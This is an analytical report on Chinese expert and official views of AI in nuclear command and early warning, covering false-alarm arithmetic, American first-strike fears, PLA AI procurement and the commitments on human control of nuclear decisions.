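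Some writers therefore want governments to measure the safety of the whole system. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argues that errors can spread through a complex system unnoticed even if people stay involved in decisions. It proposes a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, modelled on the regulation of civilian nuclear power. Engineers would estimate the risk for each combination of AI and other components and reject any above the limit. They would do this before a crisis, so the method does not depend on quick thinking. Its weakness is that the estimates could be wrong. If engineers assumed that two detectors were independent when they shared a tenth of their false alarms, they would underestimate joint false alarms by a factor of about 100.

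Separate channels work better under time pressure because designers build in the independence beforehand, and officers only have to see whether two results agree. Richter and Tom suggest that China could use "dual algorithms", with one model assessing satellite data and another assessing radar data. The models would also need different training data. If both learned from the same simulator, a mistake in it would affect both. Officers would still have to wait for the radar to confirm the attack.

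Sensors cannot expose a forged telephone call, but Chinese leaders could use a hotline to ask Washington whether the American admiral had really given the order. A denial would be weak evidence, because a government planning an attack would deny it too. The hotline would be more useful if Washington offered something that Beijing could check, such as returning bombers to their bases in view of Chinese satellites. This takes hours, so it would help much more while a crisis is building slowly than in the minutes after an alarm.

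AI can check recordings for forgery within seconds, but as with missile warnings, most of its alarms can be false when real cases are rare. Suppose an intelligence service collects 1,000 recordings during a crisis and ten are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings would flag about 59, only nine of them fake. The tenth fake would pass, and analysts might trust it more because it had passed. Forgers can also test their work against such detectors and revise it until it passes. Detectors are useful for deciding which recordings an expert should examine first, but a leader should not treat a pass as proof that a recording is genuine.

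Chinese experts described forgeries that look like private conversations secretly recorded by a foreign intelligence service. A government can digitally sign its official messages so that receivers can confirm they are genuine, but this doesn't help detect such forgeries, because a real private conversation would be unsigned too.

Governments could also agree to restrict forgeries. Tsinghua CISS's June 2026 collection on AI in China and the United States includes a chapter by Dong Ting on possible cooperation between the two countries against AI disinformation. A pledge not to impersonate the other side's nuclear commanders would be narrow enough to interest both countries, since each could suffer from the other's mistake. But neither could easily verify it because forgers are hard to identify. The PLA's purchase requests would also give Washington reason to doubt China's pledge.

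## Do Chinese analysts think American AI threatens China's ability to retaliate?

Many Chinese analysts fear that AI could help the United States find China's mobile missiles and submarines, destroy them along with their command posts, and shoot down the few missiles China managed to fire in return. Other Chinese scholars reply that mountains, oceans and hardened silos will protect enough weapons for retaliation, however good American software becomes. The sceptics have the stronger case about the weapons, but the command system is easier to damage. Even if the fear is mistaken, it gives China a reason to put AI into its own NC3 despite the dangers its analysts describe.

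### Why so much of the literature is about the United States

Su points out that Chinese writing on AI in nuclear command concentrates on China's competitors, unlike the debates in other major powers. One reason is probably that Beijing publishes very little about its nuclear plans, so Chinese scholars can learn more about American projects than about Chinese ones. Ding and Jiang, for example, rely heavily on Western newspapers, the American defence press and the Pentagon's own announcements. These sources show what American commanders and contractors hope AI will do, which may be well beyond what it can do now.

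PLA analysts also study the United States as a model to follow, according to Su. An article that presents an American system as a threat may therefore also be an argument for building a Chinese one.

The imbalance between the two arsenals is another reason. Clubic cites an estimate of about 3,700 warheads in the US military stockpile and 620 in China's. American missile defences worried Chinese scholars long before AI did. Cai argues that the nuclear balance has been under threat particularly since 2002, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences, and that conventional weapons can already replace some functions of nuclear ones. More recently, President Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a large expansion of air and missile defences. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026)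 lists it among the ways nuclear powers are choosing deterrence over cooperation. Chinese analysts think AI could make all of these older threats worse at once.

### The New York Times review

The broadest account of this fear is the November 2026 New York Times article that reported the 90-second forecast. Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former American officials. The military researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, Stanciuc reports. 聯合新聞網 reports that Chinese experts also worry that China may fall behind in applying the technology. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Times that America's lead in advanced chips adds to the concern.

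Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, thinks Beijing fears that the United States could attack as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or started to move, according to 聯合新聞網. This would be a particular problem for China because it stores most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Crews would have to bring the two together and send launchers out during a crisis, when American surveillance would be most intense. If Chinese leaders expected such an attack, they might disperse their forces earlier, which could alarm Washington.

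Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, told the newspaper that these risks matter considerably in China's strategic thinking. Sun said China has to assess whether, in an extreme case, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's ability to retaliate. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who has discussed nuclear weapons and AI with Chinese researchers, said people talk abstractly about AI killing everyone, but such a disaster would need a mechanism. Sisson considers nuclear weapons one of the most likely.

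La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the review reports fears and forecasts, does not show that AI can already locate mobile or hidden launchers, and includes no official statement from Beijing. The number of studies shows only how much attention the subject gets. A hundred researchers reading the same American press reports could share the same mistake, and military institutes everywhere have some interest in describing threats that justify their budgets. The review is good evidence that the fear is common among Chinese specialists, but weaker evidence of what Xi believes.

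### How better attack and better defence could combine

Ding, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang give the most systematic version of the argument. They argue that AI weakens crisis stability by increasing what the United States would gain from striking first. In their account, AI improves American weapons and the aircraft that carry them, makes Chinese missile bases and submarines easier to detect, and strengthens the defences that Chinese missiles would have to get through.

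Their examples are weaker than the theory. For offence, they cite the MQ-25A, an uncrewed tanker aircraft that refuelled a Navy fighter in a 2021 test and could extend the reach of planes that may carry nuclear weapons. For defence, they cite Pathfinder, software that analyses data from North America's northern warning network. It had shown that it could detect and track small drones, a much more limited capability than intercepting a nuclear warhead. Their most relevant example is a method of dropping sensors from stealth drones and merging the data into constantly updated images of mobile missile sites and patrol patterns. But they take this from a 2015 article by the American scholars Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, so the threat to mobile missiles predates most of the AI that now worries Chinese analysts.

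The combination of American attack and missile defence is still a serious concern, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If ten Chinese missiles survived an attack and American defences had an 80% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 11%. If better tracking helped the attack destroy all but three missiles, the same defences would have a 51% chance of stopping the rest. Better tracking and better defences therefore make each other more valuable, even if both are imperfect. China can respond by adding warheads. If each of the three missiles carried three, the defences would have to stop nine warheads, and their chance of stopping them all would fall to about 13%.

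Chinese military authors had made similar arguments earlier, with more attention to non-nuclear weapons. In the 2022 article that Su excerpts, Han Hongtao wrote that AI could make conventional precision weapons better at destroying a nuclear force's main command and communications nodes, and that uncrewed systems could attack hidden launchers as soon as they found them. According to China Brief, the 2021 PLA newspaper article that warned about deceiving AI models described drone swarms getting through several layers of air defence and striking first. Their targets could include missile launchers, NC3 and early-warning systems. The attacker would then have "unilaterally assured destruction" (单方面确保摧毁), unlike the Cold War's mutually assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

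Zhang Dongdong used the same phrase in 2022 and added that some states would seek the ability to strike first for bargaining power, even if they did not intend to use it. Using it as leverage is more plausible than a surprise attack. During a confrontation over Taiwan, a US president who thought China could not retaliate might make harsher demands, and Chinese leaders who feared they could not retaliate might give way or escalate. Another author whom Su translates argues that it is enough for AI to make Chinese retaliation less credible, without destroying China's ability to retaliate.

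Huang Zhong (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, goes further in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力*, an article on intelligent weapons and power struggles between states. Huang expects countries that lead in AI to become more willing to use or threaten to use strategic nuclear weapons, and thinks countries that expect to lose an AI-driven war may turn to smaller tactical ones. The prediction about the leading countries is doubtful, because a country winning with conventional weapons has less need of nuclear ones and would put its success at risk by using them.

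### What the sceptics think AI cannot do

Jia and Wang, of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, expect AI to change conventional war but leave nuclear stability unaffected. Su translates a passage, apparently from their article, which says that AI could in theory improve reconnaissance against nuclear weapons but that the reality is less simple. In their abstract, they even argue that AI could help preserve the fragile balance between the great powers by strengthening conventional deterrence.

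China Brief gives physical reasons to doubt the threat. Drones with conventional explosives can do little damage to a reinforced silo and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Vast oceans, mountain caves and remote terrain make it hard for any autonomous vehicle to hunt submarines and mobile launchers. China Brief attributes these points to "some experts", but its reference matches Jia and Wang's article in journal and year, so the experts are probably Jia and Wang. The sceptical camp may therefore be smaller than the secondary literature suggests.

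An author in Su's collection argues that no major power has a motive to launch a nuclear first strike, because reconnaissance against nuclear weapons still suffers from limited data and enough weapons will survive such a strike for the foreseeable future. Su interprets the literature as showing that Chinese experts are fairly confident that stability will last, largely because nuclear powers work hard to harden, hide and duplicate their forces.

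The strength of the sceptics' argument depends on the weapon being targeted. AI adds little to the threat against silos because their positions are already known. An attacker would need accurate nuclear warheads to destroy them reliably. At two warheads per silo, an attack on the 320 new desert silos alone would take 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 the United States has deployed.

Mobile launchers are harder to target. A satellite may photograph one as it leaves its tunnel. If analysts take 30 minutes to spot it in the image, and a missile takes another 30 to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Software that spots it in two minutes would reduce the area to about 1,400 square kilometres, which is still far more than one warhead could cover. The launchers' reliance on roads narrows the search, though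 tunnels and decoys complicate it. The attacker would do much better with an armed drone already overhead, as Han imagined, but the drone would first have to survive deep inside Chinese airspace.

Chinese analysts disagree about whether AI threatens missile submarines. China Brief reports that some expect AI and remote sensing to let cheap underwater drones detect and follow these submarines, especially at the narrow passages the submarines use to reach their patrol areas. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing pointed out in 2024 that this matters more for China, which has fewer missile submarines than some other nuclear powers and, in the expert's view, worse ones. Sceptics reply that nobody could deploy enough drones to cover the sea.

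Both sides can be right because they have different search problems in mind. If each drone could detect a submarine five kilometres away, it would take more than 40,000 drones to cover the whole South China Sea, an area of about 3.5 million square kilometres, but only 20 to form a line across a passage 200 kilometres wide. After detecting a submarine, the drones would have to follow it for days, which is difficult for small battery-powered vehicles. Still, with only six boats and often no more than one at sea, China cannot depend on its submarines as the United States can. Some Chinese analysts also see an opportunity, since China could use large numbers of cheap drones against American submarines.

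### How close to perfect an attack would have to be

Outside China, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in 2025 that a disarming strike would remain very hard even with AI. The arithmetic in the table supports them and the Chinese sceptics. It assumes that China has 100 mobile launchers out of their bases, and that the attacker's success against one does not affect its success against the others.

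| Chance of finding and destroying each launcher (illustrative) | Launchers that survive on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

No military has come close to destroying 99 launchers out of 100, and an attacker that did would still probably face retaliation from the one left. The attacker could not rehearse against the real force, so the president would have to trust an unchecked estimate of 99.9%, and better software cannot remove that doubt. The president would also have to consider the silos and the submarines.

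This makes a deliberate American first strike very unlikely while China's force remains large and varied, but it does not entirely answer the Chinese fear. Chinese leaders may not know how well American sensors work, and they may assume the worst. The table also treats every launcher as a separate target, when all of them depend on orders from the same leaders. An attacker that could not find 100 launchers might try to cut them off from Beijing by destroying a much smaller number of command posts and transmitters.

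### When nuclear and conventional forces share a command network

The objections that China Brief reports concern silos, launchers and submarines, so they do not address the 2021 newspaper article's warning about attacks on NC3 and early warning. A drone that could barely damage a silo door could wreck a radar or an exposed antenna. China has protected its command system with underground posts and several types of communication, so some orders would probably still get through. But even a partly successful attack could leave leaders unsure whether they could retaliate.

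An American attack might cut Beijing's contact with its nuclear units by accident. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would have strong reasons to destroy the command posts and communications links that direct conventional missiles against their ships and air bases. If a nuclear brigade used the same links, it would lose contact too. Officers in Beijing might see three command posts and a warning radar destroyed in one night, and lose contact with several nuclear units. They would expect such losses from a campaign against China's conventional missiles, but also from the opening of a disarming attack.

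AI could make such accidents more likely. A targeting program that ranked command posts by how much traffic they handled would tend to put shared posts near the top, unless its designers had marked which ones served nuclear forces. AI could also prevent some accidents by helping American planners recognise nuclear links and avoid them. But China has good reason to keep those links secret, since the same information would help an attacker who did want to disarm it.

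Ding and Jiang think AI may also misread such an attack, because the same facility can serve both conventional and nuclear forces. They argue that software may fail to account for the political and strategic context, or to distinguish a conventional strike from an attempt on nuclear facilities. They expect people to defer to the software anyway, because it is fast and because people trust machines. On speed, they cite a report that a Carnegie Mellon University team working with the American military cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. As an example of trust, they cite Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators said they added little beyond approving its choices.

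Ding and Jiang add that designers may build their expectations into the software. If American engineers assume relations with China will be hostile, their system may be more likely to recommend an attack. This is plausible, but it applies equally to Chinese engineers who assume the United States wants to disarm China. Ding and Jiang's evidence on human behaviour comes mostly from conventional war, where commanders approve many strikes and grow used to it. A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons would be doing so for the first time and would probably hesitate more.

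On Kania's evidence, China's nuclear and conventional forces may share supporting systems. China could reduce the danger by separating these systems, but complete separation would cost more and might make the nuclear links easier to identify. Some planners may see a benefit in sharing, because an American president who fears hitting a nuclear link by mistake may hold back from attacking the conventional ones. Sharing discourages an attack only if Washington knows that the networks overlap and its commanders act on that knowledge during a war.

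### From fear of American AI to Chinese AI

The Chinese government has been building up its nuclear force for a decade so that enough missiles would survive a first strike, and fear of American AI gives it a reason to continue. Ding and Jiang describe this as a forced response. They list more mobile and better-hidden weapons, such as the DF-41 missile, which can carry several warheads. They also list new capabilities in electronic warfare, drones and anti-submarine warfare that could weaken American surveillance and command. If Washington sees these measures as a threat and responds in turn, an arms race follows. The buildup began before the latest AI, so AI can explain only part of it.

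Ding and Jiang expect AI to make the arms race harder to control than earlier ones. Governments dominated the early development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI and have commercial reasons to spread it quickly. Military software is also harder to inspect than silos, which can be counted. It can run in ordinary data centres, changes within months and is difficult to understand even with full access. Each government may therefore overestimate what the other has.

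They also recommend that China use AI to improve its own early-warning and command systems. In their view, this would strengthen crisis stability by giving leaders more time to decide, making the analysis more accurate and reducing the risk of misjudgement. Yet they warn in the same article that AI in nuclear decision-making has too little training data, can be deceived and encourages people to trust it too much. Chinese software would have all of these faults. The two positions are compatible if China confines AI to warning while the United States uses it to hunt for missiles, since better warning does not by itself threaten anyone's weapons. But for the reasons Ding and Jiang give, American officials could not easily verify that China was using AI only for warning, and they might suspect that faster Chinese warning was meant for launch on warning. A Carnegie Endowment report (2024) already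 describes China's growing interest in such a posture as a departure that raises urgent questions about its traditionally modest strategy.

Competition can push a government to adopt AI before it is ready. Yuan observes that militaries with more advanced AI have clear advantages over others, increasingly so in the nuclear domain. An author in Su's collection warns that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. China's leaders would feel this pressure most if they believed that American AI could soon find most of their missiles. If they instead believed Jia and Wang, they could take years to test software for NC3 and meanwhile spend the money on tunnels, spare transmitters and protected command posts.

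The fear may also make arms control harder. La Nouvelle Tribune reports the newspaper's view that it could make China less willing to limit its arsenal, and according to Actualno, Xi has not accepted Trump's calls for China to join arms control commitments. This is understandable from Beijing's side, because a treaty that capped warheads but not sensors or missile defences would fix the size of China's force while the United States kept improving its ability to find and intercept it. Ding and Jiang suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a promise by both governments not to try to deceive or corrupt the AI in each other's nuclear systems. Neither government could easily check that the other was keeping this promise.

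## How far has China put AI into its own nuclear command system?

Public sources do not confirm that any working part of China's NC3 uses AI. They show that PLA engineers have designed AI for missile warning and that the PLA is trying to buy AI for many other kinds of command work. Warning software is the most likely place for AI in China's nuclear command today, and some AI warning software may already be in service. There is much less reason to think that AI helps Chinese leaders choose a nuclear response.

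### What each kind of evidence can show

Outsiders rely on reports about particular weapons and sensors, PLA purchasing records, and the writing of Chinese analysts. A report that a satellite uses AI to recognise ships is strong evidence if it includes results, such as images or a test score. Many reports include no results, and their writers assume that if AI would improve a weapon, the weapon uses it.

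Purchasing records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than analysts' articles are, because a unit has to describe the product it is willing to pay for. The records do not show that a supplier delivered the product or that troops use it. Analysts' articles show which ideas specialists are discussing, but the PLA may never adopt those ideas, or may have adopted them in secret years earlier.

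### Systems reported to use AI

Saalman's February 2026 survey for SIPRI lists Chinese nuclear and related systems that may use AI, alongside Indian and American ones. Saalman supplemented official documents with technical papers, press reports and company material because the official documents contain so little on the subject. China's 2017 national AI plan, for example, mentions nuclear matters only in relation to the security of nuclear power.

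| Systems on Saalman's list | Reported or possible use of AI | Part of NC3? |
|---|---|---|
| Radars and early-warning platforms | Recognising targets, combining sensor data | Yes |
| DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles | Guidance and manoeuvre in flight | No |
| H-6N and H-20 bombers | Helping crews decide, combining sensor data | No, apart from the links that carry their orders |
| Jilin-1 and Taijing-4 satellites | Identifying ships and other objects | Not directly, though they could supply intelligence |
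| Drones, uncrewed vessels and the CJ-10 cruise missile | Navigation, surveillance, swarming | No |

Only the radars and early-warning platforms clearly belong to NC3. AI that steers a missile operates after leaders have ordered the launch. A drone that follows American ships may be useful to commanders, but it doesn't warn of a nuclear attack or transmit a launch order.

The evidence on the radars is also weaker than it first appears. Saalman writes in the summary that China "has integrated" decision-making and situational-awareness functions into them, but the detailed chapter mostly describes what AI may or could do. It mentions that the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began work in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and combining data from several radars. Saalman's source is a newspaper article called "When missiles meet artificial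 intelligence", so the work may have concerned missile guidance. The chapter also mentions that the Strategic Support Force, which then ran the large radars, awarded a contract in 2020 for an AI "early warning platform", but this platform was for detecting cyber threats, not missiles.

Two research projects are more relevant. Saalman reports that the Air Force Early Warning Academy has worked on AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and can turn on the way to their target. An officer can't work out where such a weapon will land from its early track alone, so a prediction would show which bases were in danger. In the other project, researchers from PLA units at Korla designed the missile-recognition system. Neither project shows that duty officers use such software.

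China's commercial satellites make it more plausible that its early-warning ground stations use AI to recognise missiles. In April 2022 China equipped the Jilin-1 Earth observation satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95% precision. This means that 95 of every 100 objects the software labels are labelled correctly, though it doesn't measure how many objects the software misses. In May 2022 an AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Recognising a missile's exhaust is a different task, but a country that could run such software in orbit in 2022 can probably run a missile classifier at a ground station.

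The Pentagon's latest annual report says a Chinese satellite alert takes three to four minutes. That speed is not evidence of AI, because software with hand-written rules could process a launch signal just as quickly. The number of false alarms the network raises would be more revealing, but China does not publish it.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

The largest public collection of evidence on the PLA's demand for AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. Their broad definition includes data storage, chips and autonomous vehicles, so the total is not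 a count of AI systems. They did not count requests by purpose because many were too vague or served several purposes. The documents are no longer online and the researchers do not cite them individually, so others cannot easily check their reading.

On command, they found that the PLA mainly wants software that forecasts unrest, political tension and natural disasters from news, social media and business data, and software that helps commanders set objectives, allocate resources and coordinate forces. One request was for software to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

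Probasco and colleagues do not say that any of the PLA requests they describe is for nuclear command. This is weak evidence that the PLA isn't buying AI for that purpose, because their collection excludes classified documents and the PLA published these requests largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before. The PLA would more likely give nuclear command work to established state firms, in secret.

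Some of the requested software could still affect a nuclear decision. A leader whose forecasting system predicts war is more likely to believe a missile alarm. Probasco and colleagues also warn that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals to Beijing if Chinese software interprets them. For instance, if an American president brought bombers home to calm a crisis, a model trained on news reports might classify the movement as preparation for an attack. Other requests match what Chinese authors hope AI will do for nuclear networks. They include software to detect intruders and hidden backdoors, and algorithms to counter jamming.

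Most of the projects were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether any of them produced a system that the PLA adopted. Requests have continued since. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one for a system based on the Chinese model DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles, and another from March 2025 for a cyber training system.

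Most reports of the PLA using AI concern work far removed from nuclear command. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 2024 and the first half of 2025 for a RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They found accounts from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many more on education and training. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up command decisions, and no concrete application. This makes it less likely that the PLA has mature software for advising on nuclear retaliation, which is a harder and more dangerous task, though secrecy could partly explain the lack of reported applications.

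### The obstacles Chinese authors name

Chinese specialists have complained about the same problems for years. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) draws on 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and examines the 59 that discussed barriers to it. In those 59, specialists worried about gathering and managing military data, building high-end sensors, testing new systems properly, and keeping networks secure and connected in a major war. Many thought the PLA was behind the US military. They also feared that untrustworthy AI could escalate a war or attack China's own troops.

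The models have changed most since then. Probasco and colleagues describe China as competitive with the United States in large language models, though still behind at the frontier. The newer articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed discuss faults typical of these models, such as hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact. Some authors also worry about "information cocoons", in which officers see only the explanations their software gives them. Others point out that AI makes mistakes no person would make, so its users may not think to look for them. A nuclear duty officer trained to spot common radar faults could miss such mistakes.

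PLA researchers writing in 2024 and 2025 still lacked enough real data on air combat and underwater operations. They propose collecting more, standardising measurements, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that learn from fewer examples. The shortage is extreme in nuclear command, though not in every part of it. When missile brigades practise receiving and confirming orders, they can record which links fail and how long messages take, and engineers could use these records to train software that manages the network.

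The purchase requests show a dependence on foreign technology. Some are for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and others are for Chinese models trained on American hardware. A shortage of advanced chips would hold back large models more than a small program that recognises missile launches. Security may be the greater problem for nuclear command. PLA researchers worry that AI systems could contain backdoors, and a planner would have good reason to keep American chips out of a system meant for retaliating against the United States.

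Low trust in AI is partly a training problem. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that a model cannot take responsibility for its actions, so its users must ask it the right questions, know its limits and decide beforehand who is accountable. PLA authors suggest standard courses and a library of worked cases. Y. Li and colleagues propose temporarily sending officers to work with AI on large civilian construction projects. That might teach an officer how a team divides work with a machine, but it offers little practice in rejecting a machine's warning under pressure.

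### Leaders who distrust their officers

The PLA's distrust of its own officers could outweigh these obstacles. Probasco and colleagues see that distrust as one motive for seeking decision-support systems. The PLA calls the officers' weaknesses the "five incapables", which Wang and colleagues explain as difficulty judging a situation, understanding superiors' intentions, making decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises. Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* cites a 2023 Pentagon report on Chinese leaders' "genuine anxieties" about how their forces would perform in combat.

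Software that proposes a plan could help a weak commander. It could also let leaders in Beijing see the data themselves instead of relying on reports relayed through several headquarters.

Some PLA researchers want to handle floods of battlefield data through mission command, which gives lower-level commanders more freedom to decide (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026). According to Air Force Times, mission command is appearing in special operations forces and on warships in distant waters. It suits nuclear forces poorly, because delegation would loosen the central control over launches that Beijing values most. If too much information reaches China's nuclear command, the Central Military Commission therefore can't pass the decisions down to the brigades. It needs more staff or better software at the top, which makes AI more attractive there than in much of the PLA.

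But distrust is also a reason to keep AI out. Officers would install the software, supply its data and report whether it had passed its tests, so a leader who suspects them of lying about missiles has equal reason to doubt what they say about AI. AI would reduce the leader's dependence on officers' honesty only if it took data straight from sensors and people outside the chain of command tested it. Satellites and radars could provide such data on an incoming attack, but the commission would still need honest reports from officers about the readiness of China's own brigades, unless it put sensors on the launchers and in the warhead stores.

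### What the writings prove about policy

Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese views on AI and nuclear weapons comes from a bibliography that Su and Jingdong Yuan published in November 2023. The European Leadership Network, a non-governmental organisation, commissioned it along with bibliographies of British, French and Russian views, and the US State Department's arms control bureau funded the project. Su and Yuan gathered official documents and Chinese-language writings from open databases. They summarised the Western debate, then compared the Chinese literature with it by topic, illustrating each point with one or more translated passages.

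This method shows that at least one Chinese author holds a view, but not how many do. A passage in favour of AI in early warning might represent two articles or 200. Starting from the Western debate makes comparison easier, but it could hide Chinese concerns that have no Western equivalent. Some of the passages are not about nuclear weapons. Two of the first concern fire control and combat aircraft performance.

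Some of the Chinese articles also restate Western work. Wen and Long's list of nuclear uses for AI follows James Johnson's 2019 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, but an American reading it in translation may take it as a sign of what the PLA plans.

English-language surveys of Chinese experts' views also overlap in their sources, so any agreement among them may rest on the same few articles. Yuan's 2026 brief cites Han Hongtao, Wu Xiaolong and colleagues, and Zhang Dongdong, whose articles also appear in the 2023 bibliography. Saalman cites Zhang and the bibliography itself.

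Chinese writing about American systems is particularly hard to interpret. An analyst who describes the dangers of AI in American nuclear command may be giving Beijing a warning that would be awkward to give directly. Bresnick made a similar assumption when he treated recommendations for improving the PLA's technology as evidence of present weaknesses, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is sensible, but it can lead a reader to see criticism the author didn't intend. Likewise, an article on American AI may simply be about America. Recommendations addressed to China, such as Ding and Jiang's advice to use AI in China's own early-warning and command systems, are safer evidence.

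It is also hard to interpret the absence of a subject from PLA publications. Wang and colleagues found little in them about the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in the subject, discuss it only in classified journals, or leave it to civilians. The choice of sources probably matters too, since most of the 16 journals Wang and colleagues searched are engineering titles such as *Control Theory and Applications*. PLA analysts had discussed escalation in other publications in 2021.

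Authors also differ in how close they are to decision-makers. Zhang Dongdong works at a maritime university and Huang Zhong at a university of foreign studies, and neither post suggests access to nuclear plans. Of the 59 articles Bresnick studied, 20 came from the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. Bresnick makes no claim about their influence, and notes that even PLA authors may not know about the latest systems or may not be allowed to discuss them.

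Statements by Chinese leaders carry more authority but give less detail. In 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should build a powerful strategic deterrence force and speed up work on "unmanned intelligent combat forces". He named these as separate goals and did not call for AI in nuclear command. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, as head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, predicted that AI would bring "a profound military revolution", a phrase so broad that it could refer to almost any military use of AI.

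Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether published ideas reach the troops by comparing PLA journals with field tests, exercises and deployments. For nuclear warning, the most useful evidence would be a manual or training report describing duty officers checking a model's output against the satellite and radar data.

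## Which nuclear decisions do Chinese officials and experts want to keep in human hands?

Chinese officials and experts broadly agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China's most explicit commitment to this, which Xi and Biden affirmed in November 2024, covers only that decision, so both countries remain free to use AI to interpret warnings, raise alert levels, draft options and transmit orders. Some Chinese experts want limits on those steps too, because a leader who sees only what a machine has selected may have little real control. The two governments have never agreed on what human control means, so each can interpret the commitment differently.

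### What the official texts cover

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. In the passage that Saalman quotes, China called for "relevant weapon systems" to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. It did not specify which systems were relevant.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, used almost the same words in a March 2024 speech that also dealt with nuclear war. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Beijing agreed with Washington about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. Chan thought Beijing might be reluctant to say so explicitly while the two governments had other disputes.

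Eight months later, Xi met Biden in Lima. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary made the same point and, unlike the earlier Chinese texts, referred to both nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

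Saalman traces the statement to official talks on AI between the two governments in Geneva in May 2024, but according to BusinessLive those talks probably did not cover nuclear decisions. Unofficial talks may have contributed more to the statement. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, introduced the dialogue's work at an event at Brookings (2025) two months after the Lima meeting.

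In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China returned to the older wording. It said that people should take "ultimate responsibility" for military AI and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. The official English version also introduced a new term, "human primacy". Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift.

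The white paper on arms control did not repeat the Lima statement's specific promise about nuclear weapons, but this may be less of a retreat than it looks. The government had used general language about human control of weapons for years before the Lima statement, and it did not withdraw the nuclear promise. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said again at a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. Still, a government that wanted to strengthen the nuclear promise would probably have repeated it in the white paper.

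The white paper's broader wording could be stricter than the 2024 statement for some weapons. If software fired a conventionally armed DF-26 missile, the launch would not breach the statement, although an American officer might mistake the missile for a nuclear one. It would breach the white paper if China counts the DF-26 as a "relevant" system. American policy has a similar gap. Saalman notes that Washington accepts "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" for conventional weapons, which makes it unclear which standard applies to missiles that can carry either warhead.

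### Why China stays out of the summit declarations

China has been much less willing to sign texts that other countries drafted. Governments meet at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits to agree on principles for military AI. According to Saalman, 58 signatories joined the 2023 Call to Action and 63 countries endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action. China endorsed neither, and it declined to sign at the February 2026 summit, as did the United States.

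The September 2024 Blueprint emphasises human control of nuclear weapons, a principle Xi affirmed with Biden two months later. China's objection to the Blueprint is therefore probably to the forum or to the rest of the text, which mostly concerns other military uses of AI.

Beijing prefers the United Nations as the forum for military AI rules and wants those rules to be broadly accepted, according to Qi Haotian's chapter in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Tsinghua center. Saalman describes the REAIM summits as driven by Western countries, even when South Korea co-hosts them. The Straits Times reports that China also argues AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Beijing has reason to suspect any rules written mainly by countries that restrict its access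 to chips.

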